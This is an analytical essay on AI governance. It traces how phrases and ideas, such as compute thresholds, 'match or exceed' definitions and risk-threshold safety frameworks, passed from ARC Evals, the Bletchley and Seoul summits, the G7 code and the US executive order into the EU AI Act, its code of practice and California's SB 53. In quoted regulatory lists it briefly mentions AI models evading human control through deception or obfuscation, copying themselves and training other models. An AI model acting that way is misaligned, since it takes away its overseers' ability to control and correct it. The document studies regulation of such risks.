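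In September 2023, ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed closing that gap with responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or scaling up its models until the protections improve. Suppose a developer decides that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon would require much stronger security against theft. If tests then show that a model is close to having this ability and the security isn't ready, the developer has to stop. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September and thanked ARC Evals for its help. ARC Evals published its own explanation a week later.

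The UK government had ties to this work. In its progress report of 7 September, the taskforce named ARC Evals as a partner in assessing risks before the summit. Christiano, one of the taskforce's advisers, had co-founded ARC Evals' parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center. One of the five summit objectives the government published that month was to identify measures individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. Before Bletchley, Donelan asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did in late October.

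The government published its own guide, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, alongside them. Under the first of its nine processes, "responsible capability scaling", the guide recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, and prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were in place. Pledges II to IV of the Seoul commitments contain much the same steps in the same order but in different words.

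Most of the guide's other processes address the same topics as the White House commitments, including red-teaming, model weight security, vulnerability reporting and ways to identify AI-generated content. British officials had therefore combined the American list with responsible scaling almost seven months before Seoul. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how governments might regulate frontier AI, cites the guide alongside the EU AI Act and the American executive order of October 2023.

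The summits still mattered to company policies. The British government asked for those policies because it was about to host a summit, and some companies might not have published anything that autumn without the request. But the idea of thresholds tied to safeguards does not come from the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions no thresholds for companies.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Declaration. The order didn't use the summit's term for the most advanced models. Forrest points out in *The Knowns and Unknowns of Crossing the AI Frontier* that it called them "dual-use" foundation models, a name that stresses that they can be used for both civilian and harmful purposes.

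The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that allows the president to demand information from industry. Companies developing dual-use foundation models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, protection of model weights and red-team test results. The Commerce Department was to decide which models the duty covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. No publicly known model had reached the higher threshold at the time.

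Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested 10^26 in an appendix to their July paper, as an example of a possible threshold and not a firm recommendation. They estimated that this much computation would cost close to $100 million or more. They liked a compute threshold because it is simple and objective, a developer can tell before training whether a model will cross it, and anyone who can afford the training can probably afford to comply. They also warned that as algorithms improve, the same amount of computation yields a more capable model each year, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. A developer could also release a model just below the threshold for someone else to train further.

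The shared number is fairly weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone who wanted a round figure somewhat above the largest training runs of 2023 would probably have chosen 10^26. The order's list of dangerous abilities is better evidence. It includes evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". The July paper has the same phrase with "and" in place of "or", and few people would independently choose wording as clumsy as "through means of". Both lists also begin with helping non-experts to design and synthesize chemical or biological weapons. The order's drafters probably used the paper, or both texts drew on some earlier draft.

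President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. The 10^26 threshold also survived, because California's legislators put it into state law.

The 10^26 threshold did not come from the summits. The White House had announced in July that it was preparing an executive order, and neither the number nor the term "dual-use foundation model" appears in the Bletchley or Seoul texts. American officials may have wanted the order ready in time for Bletchley, but that would not explain its wording. A later law that uses 10^26 is therefore evidence of the executive order's influence, even if it also uses the word "frontier".

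### Objections to the word

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues for rejecting the term "frontier AI" altogether. Critics object partly to the metaphor. In American history, the frontier was the edge of settlement, and settlers treated the land beyond it as empty even though people already lived there. Critics say the word brings this colonial story into AI, makes pressing ahead sound natural and even heroic, and draws attention away from the people who are harmed.

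Critics also consider the term friendly to industry. It flatters the products it describes, and the companies that make them had a large part in spreading it. Eight of the July paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, and OpenAI published the paper on its website as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023). Three weeks later, four companies put "frontier" in the name of their joint forum.

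"Frontier AI Regulation", the July paper, is harder to fit into this account. It said that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, discussed requiring licences for frontier models, and warned that companies might capture their regulators. Licensing could still help the largest companies by keeping out smaller rivals, a danger the paper also raised. The evidence supports the claim that the term "frontier AI" came largely from industry and researchers close to it, but not that its purpose was to keep regulation weak.

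A term can also shift attention without anyone intending it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, argues that the definition people choose affects which policy problems and tools they consider. If advanced AI means models produced by ever larger training runs, controlling compute looks like the obvious policy. The review finds "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI system" more suitable in many contexts, partly because they describe systems that already exist. The British government dropped "foundation model" from the name of its taskforce, and the new name fits harms from ordinary models, such as biased decisions, less well.

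The main argument for keeping the term is that people need a name for the most advanced models of the moment. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* calls it "very helpful" for that purpose, since so much AI governance work concerns those models, but cautions that governance should not deal only with them. New and unexpected abilities tend to appear first in the most capable systems, so it makes sense to test those systems with particular care.

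"Frontier" works less well as a legal category. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, an analysis from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, observes that a definition based on danger would in time include models far behind the state of the art, which is not what "frontier" ordinarily means. Under the summit definition, an older model stops counting as frontier as others advance, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

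## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The strongest match between a summit text and a binding law is a fourteen-word phrase that recital 110 of the EU AI Act shares with the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration. In the recital, lawmakers credited "international approaches" with raising the problem of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

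Two drafters are very unlikely to have arrived separately at "issues of control relating to alignment", a clumsy way to describe AI systems that don't do what people want. The shared wording is also long enough to show up in a search for ten-word sequences. The recital's drafters attributed the concern to international texts. The EU and six of its member states had signed the declaration, so European officials knew the wording and may have proposed some of it.

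However, only one of the eight items on the recital's list comes from the Bletchley Declaration. The rest of the list closely follows a code of conduct that the EU and seven governments had published two days earlier.

### The G7 code in recital 110

The EU takes part in the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, but is not counted as one of the seven. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and on 30 October they published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) summarizes the code's eleven recommended actions. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks. The G7 gave examples of these risks, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quoted several of them when the code came out.

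| Item in recital 110 | Bletchley Declaration | G7 code |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and problems of control | Same fourteen words | Covers misuse, in other words |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Mentions biotechnology | Nearly the same wording |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Mentions cybersecurity | Same item |
| Tool use, control of physical systems, critical infrastructure | Absent | Same item |
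| Self-replication and training other models | Absent | Same ten words |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | Mentions bias mitigation | Same item |
| Disinformation, privacy and threats to democratic values | Mentions disinformation and privacy | Same item |
| A chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community | Absent | Same item |

The item on self-replication is the easiest to trace. The G7 code includes a warning about models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models", and the recital repeats that phrase word for word, including the quotation marks around "self-replicating".

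Two other items show signs of editing. The G7 was concerned that AI could lower barriers to entry "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". The recital's drafters cut the reference to non-state actors and kept "including for weapons development", so the item applies to anyone, including governments. The item on cyberattacks refers to "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled", with "which" missing after "in". A writer could easily drop the word while rearranging someone else's sentence, and the error remained when the law was published.

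The G7 list probably drew on the White House commitments of July 2023, which already covered chemical, biological and radiological risks and self-replication. All eight subjects of those commitments reappear among the G7's eleven actions, which add company risk policies, technical standards and data protection. The most likely route for most of recital 110's list is therefore from the White House commitments through the G7 to the AI Act, rather than through the Bletchley Park summit.

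### What a recital can do in law

A recital creates no duty by itself, but it can guide the interpretation of a vague article. The Act's definition of systemic risk is vague enough for this to matter. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the definition in full. A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and sell the resulting products.

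Suppose a company decided not to test whether its model could copy itself, on the grounds that no such incident had ever harmed anyone in Europe. The Act's articles require the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks but don't mention self-replication. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could cite recital 110 as evidence that lawmakers had this danger in mind. It would still need to show that the danger fits the definition of systemic risk and that the company had breached an article.

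The wording of the borrowed list weakens it further. Lawmakers reported the concerns identified "so far" in international approaches, but did not declare that every item on the list is always a systemic risk.

People have nevertheless used the list in arguments about what the law requires. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to European commissioner Henna Virkkunen while experts were drafting the code of practice, quotes the list's items on bias, disinformation and privacy.

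### When each phrase entered the Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In December 2022, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a position that included rules for general-purpose AI systems. Parliament's position of June 2023 first brought the term "foundation model" into the legal text, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. Parliament wanted duties for all foundation models, whatever their level of risk.

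The three institutions then negotiated a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues. Before the meeting of 24 October 2023, Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a report that proposed dividing the models into three tiers. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry response, describes the second tier as placing additional requirements on "very capable" foundation models. The Bletchley summit was still a week away, so its declaration cannot be the source of the idea that the most capable models should carry extra duties.

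On 7 November Spain proposed giving the Commission sole power to investigate and enforce certain duties. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that this proposal singled out "high-impact" foundation models for adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Three days later the negotiations broke down. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023), France, Germany and Italy wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and in a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. All three belong to the G7, which had published a code of conduct less than three weeks earlier. That code may have influenced their proposal, but their objection to regulating the technology did not depend on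 it.

On 19 November, the Commission circulated a compromise that replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and introduced codes of practice, partly to satisfy the three governments. The Bletchley Declaration also refers to "general-purpose AI models", but the Council had used "general purpose AI systems" since 2022, so EU negotiators did not need to borrow "general-purpose" from the declaration.

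The next surviving document is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Council's Spanish presidency sent to national governments on 28 November. It contains a category of "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", a definition of high-impact capabilities and a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. None of its few recitals lists the risks now in recital 110.

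Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December, and in January 2024 officials did further technical work to align the recitals with the agreed articles. The earliest draft containing the future recital 110, then numbered 60m, is in Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024). A note beneath the recital attributes the text to "GSC", presumably the General Secretariat of the Council, the civil service that prepares the Council's documents. The draft already contains the Bletchley phrase and the whole G7 list, and it already omits the "which". Only two words changed before publication: "devote attention" became "pay attention", and the "degree" of a model's autonomy became its "level".

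| Element of the Act | In the drafts by | Could Bletchley be the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for foundation models | 14 June 2023 | No, too early |
| Extra duties for very capable models | 24 October 2023 | No, too early |
| "High-impact" models | 7 November 2023 | Possible, but the declaration doesn't use the term |
| Codes of practice | 19 November 2023 | Unlikely; they answered three governments' objections |
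| "Match or exceed" test | 28 November 2023 | Yes |
| "Systemic risk" as the category's name | 28 November 2023 | No, the declaration doesn't use the term |
| Threshold of 10^25 operations | 7 December 2023 | No, the declaration contains no number |
| "Alignment with human intent" | 21 January 2024 | Yes, almost certainly |

The phrase closest to Bletchley's wording was therefore among the last added, most likely by officials after the politicians had settled which duties would apply to which models. There is no sign that the phrase helped create those duties, though it helped explain them.

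### The "match or exceed" test

The other likely borrowing from Bletchley has more legal force, because Article 3 of the EU AI Act uses it in a definition. Capabilities count as high-impact if they "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", and recital 111 repeats the definition. At Bletchley, governments had defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

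The Act's and Bletchley's definitions both compare a model with the best existing models, so this is a definitional match, but the verbatim match is weaker. From "match" to "models", the Act's wording contains eleven three-word sequences and Bletchley's contains nine. They share three, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 3/17, or about 0.18. The Frontier Model Forum's definition of July 2023 has the same similarity to the Act's.

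The words "match or" appear in the British government's definition of September 2023 and in the Bletchley Declaration but not in the Forum's definition, so the Act follows the British version on this point. The declaration took this clause unchanged from the earlier British definition, so the EU's drafters could have found it in either text. The G7 code is a less likely source because, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, its drafters avoided a rigid definition and referred simply to "the most advanced AI systems". The EU's drafters could also have written a comparison with the best existing models independently, because it is a natural way to describe the top of a fast-moving field. The date and the shared five-word phrase "match or exceed the capabilities" make borrowing more likely than not, but the case is much weaker than for recital 110.

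The differences between the two definitions mostly make the Act easier to enforce. "Recorded" capabilities are ones that somebody has measured, and the Act calls for evaluating them with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act's category covers only general-purpose models, so it leaves out the narrow systems that the Bletchley signatories included.

Under the Act's definition alone, as under the summit definition, a model could drop out of the category as its competitors improved. The compute threshold largely prevents that. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities even if newer models have overtaken it, unless the Commission raises the threshold. Its provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below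 the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, considering factors such as the number of users and the tools the model can operate. The Bletchley definition has no threshold, rebuttal process or designation power, since no government had to decide which companies it covered.

### Why the category is called "systemic risk"

Recitals 110 and 111 of the AI Act refer to "systemic risks" and don't use "frontier", the word the British government had put at the centre of its summit. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the compromise on foundation models to Parliament's substantive proposals, the Council's structure, and elements of earlier EU laws on digital markets and services. One of these laws, the Digital Services Act, already required very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks their services created.

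The Council's note of November 2023 contains draft recitals on how the two laws relate. One describes the platforms' duty to address "actual or foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes", including those caused by disinformation. The opening sentence of recital 110 has nearly the same phrase, with "reasonably" added before "foreseeable". The recital therefore starts with the EU's own language about online platforms, and material from the Bletchley and G7 lists comes later.

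The EU's use of "systemic risk" rather than "frontier model" affected what the law covers, because a systemic risk is a kind of harm and the EU had to say which harms qualified, whereas "frontier" only means that a model is ahead of most others. In the November draft, these harms were serious negative effects on products, capital, services and society, including risks to national security, public policy and public health. In the final version, lawmakers removed national security, which lies outside the Act's scope, and added fundamental rights. Nobody at Bletchley had to choose which harms qualified, because the declaration mentions human rights and catastrophic misuse in different paragraphs and attaches no duties to either.

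### Where 10^25 came from

The compute threshold was a compromise between Parliament and the Council. The Council's mandate for the final negotiations set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The compromise text that Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) described on 7 December set it at 10^25. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note on the final deal, explains that this was higher than Parliament had initially wanted.

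The Council's opening figure of 10^26 matched the one in President Biden's executive order, issued four weeks before the November note. The order is a plausible source, although 10^26 was also an obvious round number. No publicly known model had reached that figure, so the compute test would at first have covered none. The Council's draft also offered a second way into the category, by presuming that any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had a significant impact on the market.

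The EU and American thresholds differ today mainly because of the tenfold reduction. That reduction came from bargaining in Brussels, where neither side could have cited a compute threshold from the Bletchley Declaration or the G7 code, because neither document contains one.

The Commission's duty to adjust the threshold over time helped win France's support. Agence Europe's *AI Act member states give green light to political agreement* reports that France accepted the deal after securing regular updates. Raising the threshold would exempt companies whose models are no longer near the top, so a government with a national AI company to protect had good reason to ask for revisions.

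The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals, reproduced in the online guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, describe changes to the duty to promote AI literacy, new bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, later deadlines for high-risk systems, and new powers for the AI Office. None of the 47 opens by describing a change to the Act's recital 110, recital 111 or compute threshold, so the borrowed wording appears to be unchanged.

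### The Seoul pledges and the code of practice

Safety frameworks and the kind of risk thresholds that companies accepted in Seoul entered the EU's rules through the code of practice. The Act's articles do not mention a safety framework and contain no such thresholds.

The Act gave the code's drafters a reason to look abroad. As early as November 2023, the draft articles called for codes of practice "taking into account international approaches", and a recital in the January draft directed the AI Office to do the same. The Seoul commitments were still months away, but the instruction was open-ended, and when experts began writing the code in the autumn of 2024, the commitments were an obvious approach to consider. Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw the same clause as an opening for the G7 code.

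The code's second draft already resembled the Seoul commitments. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) compares the two and finds the core elements of company safety policies in both. Signatories of the draft code would adopt and implement a "Safety and Security Framework" and make it available to the AI Office. They would describe tiers for each systemic risk, including the level at which the risk would be unacceptable without further safeguards. Where possible, the tiers would follow a fixed scale for comparing companies and would align with "best practice and international approaches".

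The second draft of the code went further than the Seoul commitments in several places. It asked companies to identify the pathways, or series of events and conditions, by which a model could cause harm. It also asked for their best estimates of when particular risks might arise, such as a range of dates or a probability distribution. In Seoul, companies had agreed to set thresholds but not to forecast when they would cross them.

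The draft said the framework was to contain the company's "risk management policies" for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A recital in the January 2024 version of the Act, four months before the Seoul summit, had already given "risk management policies" as an example of how providers could assess and mitigate those risks. The drafters seem to have put content suggested by the Act into a kind of document that companies were already publishing.

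The final code of July 2025 kept this design. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a company must decide in advance what levels of risk are acceptable, keep risks below them, and document its compliance in a general framework and a report on each model. The table compares the eight Seoul pledges with the closest provisions in the code or, where they match better, in the Act's recitals.

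| Seoul pledge | Closest EU provision | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Code: identify and analyse systemic risks | Four risks are compulsory |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Code: risk tiers and acceptance criteria | The AI Office can examine them |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds | Code: safety and security measures, set out in the framework | The measures become part of showing legal compliance |
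| IV. Plan for a crossed threshold, including holding the model back | Code: decisions to proceed depend on whether risk is acceptable | Also covers continued use of a model |
| V. Keep investing in better methods | Act: assess and mitigate risks continuously | Concerns the risks, not investment in methods |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Code: define and document responsibilities at every level | Much more detailed |
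| VII. Be transparent with the public | Code: framework and model reports for the AI Office | The main reader is a regulator |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | Act: internal or independent external testing | Concerns who tests, not what the company explains |

The first four pledges closely match their counterparts in structure. In both texts, a company assesses a risk, compares it with a level chosen beforehand, applies safeguards, and decides whether to go ahead. The pledges on accountability and openness match less closely, and some of the similarity there would be expected in any safety regime, since most organisations that manage serious hazards assign responsibility for them.

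The code shares few notable phrases with the Seoul commitments, even where the two have the same structure. The Seoul companies wrote of "thresholds" and "intolerable" risks, while the code uses "tiers", "acceptance criteria" and "acceptable" risks, which are closer to the ordinary language of risk management.

The code also gives companies less freedom than the Seoul text to choose what they measure. The Seoul text let them define thresholds in several ways, while the final code requires the tiers for the four compulsory risks to be measurable and to refer to model capabilities. Companies may add other measures, and they still choose where to set the tiers.

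Signatories' legal protection weakened between drafts of the Act. In the Council's draft of November 2023, following an approved code created a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators would assume a company was obeying the law unless they could show otherwise. The January draft reserved that presumption for compliance with formal European standards, and allowed providers to rely on a code only "to demonstrate compliance". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and AI Frontiers both still describe the code as providing a presumption. The difference may be small in practice as long as the Commission accepts the code as adequate, but signatories have less protection than the word "presumption" suggests.

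### Seoul, or the companies' own frameworks?

The code's drafters could have taken its structure from the Seoul commitments or from other texts. AI Frontiers compares the code's framework to the companies' existing safety policies, three of which were public before the Seoul summit. The British government's guide of October 2023 had also recommended setting thresholds in advance and linking them to safeguards. The drafters probably knew all of these texts.

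The drafters' careers make it even harder to tell which source the code drew on. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code's safety chapter, lists nine of the experts who chaired the drafting. They include Yoshua Bengio, who had advised Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce; Markus Anderljung, first author of the July 2023 paper on frontier regulation; and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute. These experts had worked alongside the people who developed the idea of risk thresholds, so they did not need to get it from a summit document. Some of the code's contributors also worked on American policy.

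The Seoul summit may have added industry agreement. By the time the experts started drafting the code, 16 companies had promised to write frameworks with thresholds, so the EU could present its requirement as something the industry had already accepted. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar commitments in late 2024, which Pistillo also compares with the company policies. They promised to define "realistic" baselines for safety risks and to manage risk throughout development and deployment. After so many companies had accepted the requirement, any one of them would have found it harder to call it unreasonable. However, no public record shows that this argument swayed the code's drafters, and Meta, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign the code.

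Comparisons of the code with company practice must also allow for the code's influence on the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the code's measures with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. On decision-making, for example, it compares each company's policy with the code's rules on who is responsible and its requirement that companies base go/no-go decisions on whether systemic risks are acceptable. The Anthropic and OpenAI versions date from the spring of 2025, before the final code came out in July. Meta's followed four days after the code, xAI's in August and Google DeepMind's in September. If one of these later three resembles the code, the company may have been adapting its policy to the EU's rules. Using only versions published before the final code would reduce this problem, but those companies could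 still have read earlier drafts.

### From eight risks to four

The code's drafters had to turn the long list in recital 110 into a process companies could follow. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the result as two tracks. In the first, a provider considers what its model can do and how those abilities might show up in use, then checks each possible risk against the Act's definition. The second requires every provider to assess four named risks, regardless of what the first track turns up: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

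*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension during the negotiations over whether "systemic risk" should focus on extreme dangers or give other risks equal weight. The final code includes risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole among its general types of risk, but the four compulsory risks come largely from the field of AI safety. These four cover fundamental rights only to a small extent, mainly under harmful manipulation.

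Recital 110 includes bias, discrimination and privacy, but the compulsory list does not. A company would have to assess them on the first track only if it concluded that the risk was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities and met the rest of the definition. The first condition is hard to meet for bias, because less capable models also display it.

The code's shorter list of risks is closer to the Bletchley Declaration than the recital's list was. In the declaration's paragraph containing the phrase about human intent, the governments singled out problems of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The code's four risks are much the same, except that biotechnology is widened to include chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers, and manipulation replaces disinformation. Most of the items the drafters left off the compulsory list came from the G7 code. Company frameworks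 had focused on several of the same dangers since 2023, so the resemblance is poor evidence that anyone consulted the declaration.

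## US state laws on frontier models

Like the EU code, California's frontier AI law resembles the Seoul commitments in structure. Its sources are easier to trace because legislative staff recorded where several clauses came from. They credited a vetoed California bill, the EU AI Act, a report by state-appointed experts and the companies' own practices, but did not credit any summit.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

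Senator Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to adopt a "safety and security protocol" before training a frontier model. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor, and assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the bill's scope. California did not get the idea of a mandatory safety document from the Seoul summit, because the bill predates it.

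When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it targeted. He still wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and he asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. It published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025.

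Wiener's second bill, SB 53, kept the protocol but dropped most of the other duties. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the 8 July version. That version required large developers to publish a protocol and a report on each new model, but it set no standard for how safe their practices had to be and didn't mention capability thresholds.

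### How capability thresholds entered the bill

The committee thought the bill focused too much on developers' testing and safeguards and too little on what their models could do. To make this point, it cited two company documents that the expert report had already quoted. In one, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for helping with cyberattacks. In the other, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross the company's "high risk threshold". The committee called such thresholds "ubiquitous" among developers, and Wiener agreed to make companies disclose theirs.

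Companies set thresholds in their safety frameworks and reported on them when they released models. The expert report quoted those reports, and the committee cited the quotations as its reason for the amendment, which is unusually direct evidence of where a clause came from. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit. The summit may still have contributed indirectly, because thresholds probably became more common after 16 companies promised to set them, but the committee didn't make that argument.

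The July amendment would require developers to disclose their thresholds, how they would tell whether a model had reached one, and what they would do if it had. They would also have to tell the state's attorney general the first time a model reached a threshold.

The analysis gives sources for other July amendments. The committee limited the bill to companies with annual revenue above $100 million and noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its proposal for a transparency law. It added annual audits from 2030, citing the expert report and New York's RAISE Act. Because the RAISE Act required incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in SB 53, the committee also added a 24-hour deadline for emergencies. In a letter reproduced in the analysis, the bill's supporters wrote that some required parts of the protocol mirrored the expert report and others mirrored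 Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose.

### From "protocol" to "framework"

In a second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, the committee listed the ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet objections.

| | Bill of 8 July | Committee amendments, 16 July | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required document | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
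| Capability thresholds | Not mentioned | Disclose thresholds, how to assess them and planned actions | Describe approach to defining and assessing them |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties apply | No minimum | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
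| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |
| Power over the law's scope | Attorney general can change it | Attorney general can change it | Department of Technology can recommend changes |

The legislators renamed the required document but kept its definition word for word. Both the protocol and the framework are "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The bill's history weakens the case that the term "frontier AI framework" shows influence from Seoul, where companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, because the same duty had a different name two months earlier.

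The committee didn't explain the new name, but it was closer to the companies' usage. Meta had given its policy the same title, *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025.

The July bill used "frontier" in its title and findings but defined only "foundation model" and "large developer". In a letter to the committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that the bill didn't define a "frontier" model. The September version defined "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The Chamber had wanted a definition based on risk, but the legislators based theirs on compute.

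The legislators made some of the July text vaguer. Developers no longer had to describe their practices "in specific detail", only how they "approach" each subject. Instead of setting out what they would do at each threshold, they had to describe how they apply safeguards after an assessment, and a model reaching a threshold no longer counted as a reportable incident. But the legislators also strengthened one duty by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks as well as publish them.

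### The enacted law and the Seoul pledges

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. Section 22757.12 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must describe, followed by duties on reporting, updates and redactions. The table matches them with the eight Seoul pledges.

| Seoul pledge | Closest part of section 22757.12 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
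| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | (a)(2), (a)(10): assess dangerous capabilities and risks from internal use | California's duties centre on release and internal use |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | (a)(2): define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | No level of risk counts as intolerable |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds | (a)(3), (a)(7): apply safeguards after assessments; protect model weights | Safeguards don't have to keep risk below a set level |
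| IV. Plan for a crossed threshold, including holding the model back | (a)(4): review assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy | No duty to hold a model back |
| V. Keep investing in better methods | (a)(1), (a)(6), (b): use standards and best practices; review the framework yearly | Concerns the document more than research |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | (a)(9): have internal governance practices | No mention of resources |
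| VII. Be transparent with the public | (a), (c), (f): publish the framework and model reports | A company must describe and justify any redactions |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | (a)(5), (c)(2): describe the use of third parties | Little difference |

Every pledge has some counterpart in the law. Pledges II to IV and items (2) to (4) also follow the same order, from thresholds to safeguards to the decision about release. This is a structural match, but the shared order is weak evidence of borrowing because it is the natural order for the work. Item (8), on responding to safety incidents, has no counterpart among the pledges.

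California's law and the Seoul list of best practices share very little distinctive wording. The clearest example is "unreleased model weights", but the Seoul list copied that phrase from the White House commitments of July 2023, and California's legislators could have found it there too.

Item (1), which legislators added in September, requires a developer to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Legislators did not define these terms, so a company could cite the Seoul commitments as an example of industry consensus, much as the EU's drafters could treat them as an "international approach".

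The findings at the start of the bill came closest to mentioning Seoul. The July version stated that developers had "already voluntarily committed to creating safety and security protocols". The White House commitments contain no such promise, so the best-known match is the Seoul commitments, though companies can also make this commitment in their own policies. The enacted version dropped the reference to a commitment and instead credited the major developers with having "voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks "as an industry best practice".

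The law's findings, definitions and duties for developers don't mention a summit, and neither do the passages that the committee quoted from the expert report. Each of the committee's analyses refers to a summit only once, in a footnote that gives "AI Action Summit" as part of the citation for the International AI Safety Report. Anthropic's letter of support doesn't mention a summit either. The company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples.

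The committee named quite a few influences on the bill, including an Anthropic blog post, but didn't mention the Seoul commitments, which suggests that the commitments didn't play a large part. Still, legislators don't have to cite their sources, and Wiener's staff probably knew about them.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risks

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations for the first training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. The law would cover the finished model because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

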